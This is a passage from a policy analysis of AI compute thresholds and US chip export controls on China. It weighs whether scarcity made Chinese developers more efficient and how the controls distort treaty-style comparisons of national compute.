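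Barnett considers what happens if that trend continues. A regulator can keep lowering the threshold while training still happens in monitored data centres. Once a small, unmonitored cluster is enough, nobody can enforce a lower threshold, and if one consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model, limits on compute would no longer work. By the same arithmetic as before, after about five years of algorithmic progress at 3× a year, or two and a half at 10×, a single H100 running for one year could do the work of a 10^25 FLOP run. No current evidence shows that catastrophic danger begins at 10^25 FLOP, so these figures estimate when one chip could reach a given capability, not when a disaster would happen.

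Other developments could bring that point forward. Developers might learn to spread one training run over many small clusters, each of them legal. Models might become dangerous by reasoning for longer, which uses no extra training compute. The draft's research restrictions could also fail, because they rely partly on interviews with the few thousand or tens of thousands of people able to do the research. Failure is especially likely if AI systems do the research. Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse and sees no clear sign by which governments would know they had waited too long. Barnett therefore wants them to act early, by tracking chips and keeping chip production concentrated in a few firms. The argument relies on MIRI's view that advanced AI could end in human extinction. Someone who finds that unlikely could accept the arithmetic and still prefer to adapt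 as capabilities spread.

### The defence of compute as a first filter

Some critics would drop compute as a measure well before that point. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from Cohere, contrasts compute with the thresholds doctors use for low birth weight, where the link to harm is direct and well established. It notes that Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many. Cohere sells AI models and has a commercial interest in lighter rules, but the example is fair. The company would consider dynamic thresholds or other measures alongside compute.

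Heim and Koessler respond that a filter can misjudge some models as long as it is easy to apply, hard to evade and available before training starts, and that no other measure meets all three requirements. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time on reports and tests, and can then show that the model is safe. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likewise describes a threshold as a trigger for scrutiny, not a final judgement.

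They also expect the most dangerous new capabilities to appear first in the largest training runs, because the companies with the most compute can use efficient methods too. The record mostly supports this, as American companies have led Epoch AI's index since 2023. But the filter works less well on followers, who reach the same capability later with less compute. Erben and colleagues, one of whom is Heim, concede that pre-training compute has become less closely linked to capability as developers rely more on reasoning, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

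This defence works for thresholds but not for dividing duties between states. If a threshold misclassifies a model, an evaluation can correct the mistake. A formula for dividing duties has no later stage, so any error in the compute figure carries over into the states' shares. The defenders never proposed using compute for that purpose. Negotiators who want to do so would do better to use the unadjusted compute count and argue openly about an allowance for efficiency than to write a multiplier of 1.6 into a treaty when the same evidence also supports 0.7.

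## Whether export controls widen the gap between compute and capability

China has few advanced chips partly because the United States refuses to sell it the best ones. A treaty that compared the two countries by compute would use a figure that the United States has spent four years trying to push down, while Chinese developers have looked for ways to need less compute.

### US chip controls since 2022

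In October 2022 the United States banned exports to China of any AI chip at least as capable as Nvidia's A100. According to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, the aim was to make it harder for China to develop and run AI models at scale. Nvidia then sold China the H800, which had slower links between chips than the H100 but did arithmetic just as fast. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) reports that the Commerce Department recognised its mistake within a month but took a year to correct it.

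The October 2023 rule banned the H800. It also required a licence to sell controlled chips anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in certain countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Chinese companies could still buy the H20, which is 6.7 times slower than the H100 at arithmetic but has the high memory bandwidth that suits running models. In December 2024 the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory. The press had reported the plan in July, so Chinese companies had about five months to stockpile.

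In 2025 the Trump administration required licences for the H20 too, which interrupted sales. Nvidia took a multibillion-dollar charge on its inventory (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*). Washington later approved H20 sales, but Beijing refused to let the chips in. McGuire thinks the refusal was almost certainly a negotiating tactic.

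In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced its presumption of denial for H200 exports to China with case-by-case review. The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) caps shipments of each product to China at half of what American customers receive, and requires an American laboratory to test the chips first. *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026) cites an estimate that Chinese companies could get up to 890,000 H200s under this policy. Chinese customs initially blocked the chips.

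Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. In May 2026, BIS (2026) told exporters that they still needed a licence to supply advanced chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, but this guidance did not restrict most renting. A rule that took effect on 19 November restricted much of it. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

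Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it counts for about 16,000 units, and the limit is roughly 750 H100s. DeepSeek's cluster for V3 was almost three times that size.

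Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

### How controls can make a weaker state look more efficient

Export controls could affect the ratio of capability to compute in three ways. Engineers who cannot buy more chips may search harder for methods that need fewer, which economists call induced innovation. But finding those methods takes experiments that need chips, so a shortage may also slow the search (the experiment bottleneck). Finally, controls reduce compute, and if capability falls by a smaller proportion, the ratio rises even though the state has become less capable (the denominator effect).

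The denominator effect can occur even if nobody's methods change. Suppose the larger state has 100 units of compute, the smaller state has 20, and their engineers use identical methods. If the larger state's effective compute grows 25× a year, the smaller state's best model trails by six months. Controls then cut the smaller state to 10 units. Its existing models are as good as before, so the lag grows only as new models come out. The apparent multiplier is the compute ratio divided by the effective-compute gap that the lag implies. Right after the cut, the compute ratio has doubled from 5 to 10 but the lag still implies a gap of 5, so the apparent multiplier rises from 1 to 2.

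| When | Smaller state's compute | Capability lag | Apparent multiplier | Share of compute | Share of effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the controls | 20 | 6 months | 1.0 | 17% | 17% |
| Just after | 10 | 6 months | 2.0 | 9% | 17% |
| Later | 10 | 7 months | 1.5 | 9% | 13% |
| Once the lag has adjusted | 10 | 8.6 months | 1.0 | 9% | 9% |

Just after the cut, an inspector would conclude that the smaller state's engineers had doubled their efficiency, even though they had done nothing new and the state was about to fall further behind.

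The effect can also last. If distilling foreign models adds capability worth 10 units of compute however many chips the smaller state has, cutting its chips from 20 units to 10 reduces its effective compute from 30 to 20. Its multiplier rises from 1.5 to 2, while its share of effective compute falls from 23% to 17%. A company can also protect its best model by using its remaining chips for training and cutting what it offers customers, so that its compute falls much more than its best model's score.

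A rising ratio of capability to compute is not evidence that scarcity made Chinese developers better at their work. Showing that would require evidence about their methods.

### Whether scarcity led to better methods

The idea that export controls widened the gap between compute and capability became popular as soon as DeepSeek's R1 came out. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* argues that "scarcity fosters innovation" and calls China's efficient training methods a direct result of the controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes the milder argument that Chinese developers are working around hardware limits instead of being held back by them.

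The best evidence is DeepSeek's account of its own engineering. The company limited routing between servers to suit the H800's slow links, and *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) cites this as an example of countering restrictions with innovation. The controls clearly influenced this research, but the work mostly recovered performance lost to the slow links. DeepSeek's H800s performed about as many useful operations per second as Meta's H100s, and the work did not contribute to V3's low FLOP count.

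The low FLOP count comes mainly from mixture-of-experts, which researchers at Google, a company with no shortage of chips, had applied to language models by 2017, well before the controls. DeepSeek made valuable refinements after the controls began in October 2022. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) cites an early DeepSeek model that matched Meta's Llama 2 7B with 40% of the compute. It is unknown whether DeepSeek would have done the same work with plenty of H100s, but American companies also had good commercial reasons to build such models.

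Low-precision arithmetic is a similar case. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba has pushed 4-bit versions of its Qwen models, that Moonshot built Kimi K2 Thinking to run in 4-bit precision, and that American developers and chipmakers are also moving toward low precision.

Jin and colleagues looked for a wider change in Chinese research. They searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers posted from 2022 to 2025 for terms such as "quantization", "pruning" and "low-rank adaptation", and counted authors by country. After the October 2022 controls, Chinese output on these efficiency topics rose relative to that of the United States. They describe this as an association and do not claim that the controls caused it.

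That caution is justified. The measure is the Chinese count minus the American count, compared with the same difference in the third quarter of 2022, and it does not adjust for each country's total research output. Chinese AI research as a whole was growing quickly relative to American research, so the difference would probably have widened in many topics without any controls. OpenAI also released ChatGPT less than two months after the October 2022 rule, which gave researchers everywhere a new reason to make large models cheaper to run.

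DeepSeek itself describes the shortage as a hindrance. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". According to McGuire, DeepSeek again named compute as its main constraint in the December 2025 paper on V3.2.

Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim argue in a RAND commentary that if having less compute led to better innovation, start-ups with few chips would lead the field, and they do not. But start-ups also have less money and fewer experienced researchers, so the comparison cannot show whether a well-funded, talented company innovates more when it has fewer chips.

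### Whether scarcity slows the search for methods

A shortage of chips can hold back research only if the research needs a lot of them. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) tried to measure how much compute algorithmic research needs. Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 or their predecessors. Where the paper that introduced an innovation gave enough detail, Barnett estimated the total FLOP of its published experiments and the speed of the hardware.

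Some of the most important innovations took very little compute to develop. The experiments in the original Transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, all on machines with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, but testing them could take a lot of hardware. Testing ZeRO, a method of spreading a model's training over many chips, needed hardware capable of about 50,000 trillion operations per second, or about 50 H100s.

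Barnett then asked how many of the innovations could have been developed under a strict cap on compute. Limiting each project to the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model, would have allowed about half of them, as would limiting each project to the speed of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states.

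The conclusion about export controls is reasonable for the period the study covers. Before the controls, DeepSeek had already built a cluster of 10,000 A100s, equal to about 3,300 H100s, or some 400 times Barnett's cap. No Chinese company of any size has faced a cap like that.

The study still understates how much compute research takes. It counts only published experiments, so it leaves out failed attempts and the follow-up work needed to check that an idea holds at larger scale. Some innovations also matter far more than others, so half of the innovations need not account for half of the progress. Barnett notes some biases in the other direction. Researchers short of chips would waste less compute, stop unpromising runs earlier, and look for ideas that take little compute to test.

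The compute needed to develop algorithmic innovations is also rising. Among innovations that used a measurable amount of compute, the FLOP used grew about 2.5× a year and the speed of the hardware about 2.1× a year. If that continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP. At the speed DeepSeek reached on V3, 1,000 chips would take about a month to do this. If nine ideas in ten fail, those chips would take most of a year to produce each success. That would be a serious constraint on a company with a few thousand chips, but a much smaller one on Alibaba or ByteDance.

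### Which methods need large amounts of compute

Sanderson and colleagues, whose paper first appeared as *LLM-e Guess*, asked instead whether a method helps at every scale or only when a developer has a lot of compute. They estimated how much training compute each of several well-known methods saves, mostly from figures in the papers that introduced those methods.

| Method | What it does | Estimated saving in training compute | Needs large-scale compute? |
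|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Relates all the tokens in a text to one another in parallel | 20× to 50× | Yes |
| Mixture of experts | Uses only some parameters for each token | 7× to 11× | Yes |
| Sparse attention | Refers back to only some earlier tokens | 4.8× to 7× | Yes |
| Rotary position embeddings | Encode the order of words | 1.7× | No |
| Layer normalisation | Keeps the numbers inside the model in a steady range | 1.7× | No |
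| FlashAttention | Uses a chip's memory better | None, but 2× to 4× faster | No |

The methods that save the most compute also need large amounts of it. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that export controls would slow progress but not stop it, because a developer with a fixed number of chips can still use the methods that need less.

Their own experiments support only part of this. They trained small language models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each, adding one method at a time. Combining the three methods said to help at any scale cut the compute needed by 3.5× on the smaller model but only 1.8× on the larger one. If the saving keeps shrinking, these methods offer little at the scale of V3. Sparse attention roughly doubled the compute the smaller model needed and made almost no difference to the larger one. These results are consistent with sparse attention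 saving compute only at larger scales, but none of the runs was big enough to show a saving.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, and they likewise infer that better algorithms have helped developers with the most compute more than smaller developers.

The effect of export controls on China depends largely on the size of the compute shortage. Sanderson and colleagues suggest that mixture-of-experts models bring the largest gains above about 10^23 FLOP. DeepSeek used more than 30 times that much compute to train V3, so the controls did not prevent it from using the method behind most of its savings. The controls would do more damage if the next large advance works only at 10^26 FLOP or above. American companies already train at that scale, but Chinese companies do not, as far as outsiders know.

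The evidence suggests that export controls changed which problems Chinese engineers worked on more than they changed how efficient the engineers became. The bottleneck probably did little harm up to 2025, while Chinese companies still had chips obtained before the controls or through gaps in them.

### Why compute may still decide who leads

Even if scarcity did lead to better methods, companies with more chips could use those methods too. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* and RAND both made this point soon after R1's release, and RAND added that American companies can run far more experiments.

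RAND also argues that V3 was a poor test of the controls. DeepSeek bought its A100s before the rules existed and trained V3 on H800s, which it could legally buy for a year because of the Commerce Department's mistake. With H20s, it would have needed nearly seven times as many chips to do the same arithmetic. RAND wrote this in February 2025 and expected the effects to appear later, so the events of late 2026 are a better test.

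The limited supply of Chinese chips is the main reason to expect the shortage to continue. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Because these chips are also much slower, Epoch AI puts Huawei's output at 880,000 H100-equivalents, against 23 million for Nvidia. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's total, and even the estimate most favourable to Huawei is only 6%. In late 2025, McGuire similarly forecast about 4% for 2026, even if Huawei made far more chips than public estimates suggested.

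Memory is the bottleneck for Huawei, which relied on foreign high-bandwidth memory that it had stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects it to use up the stockpile in 2026. Half of this year's Huawei chips use slower memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity. If Huawei had to use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times China's own supply that year, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

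Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents would still increase the roughly 1.8 million already in China by about half. But 23 million new H100-equivalents from Nvidia would more than double the world's total of about 20 million. If China received none of them, its share of the world's compute would fall from about 9% to about 6%, even though its stock grew.

### What happened after the November 2026 rule

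Chinese companies reported trouble almost at once. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg broadcast of 27 November in which Wei Sun of Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, described the effects. Tencent said its next model would be late and development would slow. Alibaba expected its cloud business to grow more slowly until 2028 and said it would train its next model on Chinese chips. Z.AI had also delayed a model because of the restrictions, according to reports cited on the programme.

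Sun expected companies that only develop models, such as Z.AI and Moonshot, to suffer most. DeepSeek might do better because it designs for efficiency and has already used Huawei chips for some training. In Sun's view, Chinese chips can handle some of the work of running models, but training frontier models still needs the most advanced processors.

DeepSeek was short of compute too. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) describes reports from November that the company had begun cutting off long conversations and capping daily use for free users. Those limits affect how many people can use a model, not how capable it is, so a measure based on DeepSeek's best model would not reflect them.

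These reports are good evidence of a shortage, but weak evidence of how much the new rule contributed to it. The broadcast came eight days after the rule took effect, and data centres that already served Chinese customers had almost three months left to apply for licences, so much of the immediate effect must come from what companies expect. Moonshot had already paused new subscriptions for lack of compute in the summer, and a company with a late model has an obvious reason to blame Washington. The most informative evidence will be how good the delayed models are when they come out, and how well Alibaba's model trained on Chinese chips compares with those trained on Nvidia chips.

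If the shortage slows Chinese models, their lag should grow from the seven or eight months that Epoch AI and CAISI measured. The increase might take a year or more to appear, because developers had already trained many of the next models when the rule took effect.

### What the lag cannot reveal about the controls

Measuring the effect of export controls would require comparing China's models today with the models it would have had without them, which nobody can observe. Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese models starts in 2023, after the first controls, so it also lacks a baseline from before them.

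The same observed lag is compatible with export controls having very different effects. Suppose the United States has ten times China's compute, Chinese models trail by eight months, and American effective compute grows 25× a year. China's efficiency multiplier is then about 1.2. Suppose also that without the controls China would have had twice as many chips, making the ratio five to one. How long the lag would have been depends on how scarcity affected China's efficiency.

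| Effect of scarcity on Chinese efficiency | Multiplier without controls | Lag without controls | Months added by the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled it | 0.6 | 8.0 months | 0 |
| No effect | 1.2 | 5.4 months | 2.6 |
| Halved it | 2.3 | 2.8 months | 5.2 |

An eight-month lag is therefore consistent with both induced innovation and the experiment bottleneck. The controls add nothing to China's lag in the first row and account for most of it in the last.

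The number of chips China would have had without the controls is also a guess. The Chinese government blocked H20s and, at first, H200s, so some of the shortage is its own choice. The controls may also have encouraged investment in Chinese chipmaking that will produce more chips later. Rhodium Group wrote in early 2025 that it was still unclear whether the controls would make China fall significantly behind. The evidence in the table is also inconclusive, although the late models of 2026 make the first row harder to believe.

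### How controls distort a comparison of national compute

Among states that can buy chips freely, compute is at least a rough measure of how much each has invested in AI. If Britain had twice as much compute as France, the most likely explanation would be that British companies had spent more. China's compute also depends on what the US Commerce Department will license, so a twofold difference between China and a state not under export controls would be a less reliable guide to what their developers can do.

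A treaty that divided duties by compute would let one member change another's share of the duties. The largest American owners hold 14 million H100-equivalents and 1.8 million are inside China, so China's share is about 11%. If the United States licensed 890,000 H200s, each equal to roughly one H100, and China let them in, China's share would rise to 16%. Denying the licences would keep China's duties lower and America's higher. The five-point rise is as large as the correction from an efficiency multiplier of 1.5, but it would happen without any improvement in methods.

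The controls also push Chinese developers towards sources of capability that a count of chips leaves out, such as distillation, smuggled chips and open-weight models. Jin and colleagues measured interest in open models by tracking how often developers copied code repositories on GitHub around four American policy announcements, three of them export controls. Copies of language-model repositories rose by 0.143 per repository per week for developers they classed as Chinese, and by 0.012 for those they classed as American. But they inferred nationality from the time of day and assigned 18 of the 24 hours to China, so the Chinese group probably includes many Europeans and Indians.

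Tighter controls can also make a count of compute more accurate. If the November rule cut off every chip that Chinese companies rent abroad, they would lose more than a third of the compute in ChinaTalk's estimate. The recorded total leaves out rented chips, so it would stay at 1.16 million H100-equivalents. Actual compute would fall from 2.4 times the recorded amount to about 1.6 times, and Chinese engineers would appear to have become less efficient. If some of the rented work moved to smuggled chips, the count would leave those out too.

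Replacing Nvidia chips with Huawei's creates an error in the other direction, because rated speed overstates how well Huawei's chips perform. McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers found Huawei's 910C to perform only 60% as well as an H100, although its rated speed is close. The error will grow as Huawei chips make up more of China's stock.

Controls also give the controlled state a reason to hide its chips. In the late 2010s and early 2020s, American sanctions often followed Chinese announcements of new supercomputers, and China began to publish less about them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* recorded fewer new Chinese systems in 2021 and 2022 but more again in 2024, and judges that the secrecy has had little effect on its data so far. A treaty would require much more disclosure than public announcements. Inspectors who recorded the Nvidia chips in a Chinese data centre would be collecting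 evidence of smuggling for the United States, which prosecutes it. Beijing would be unlikely to agree unless the United States promised not to use the records for enforcement, or legalised the chips that China declared.
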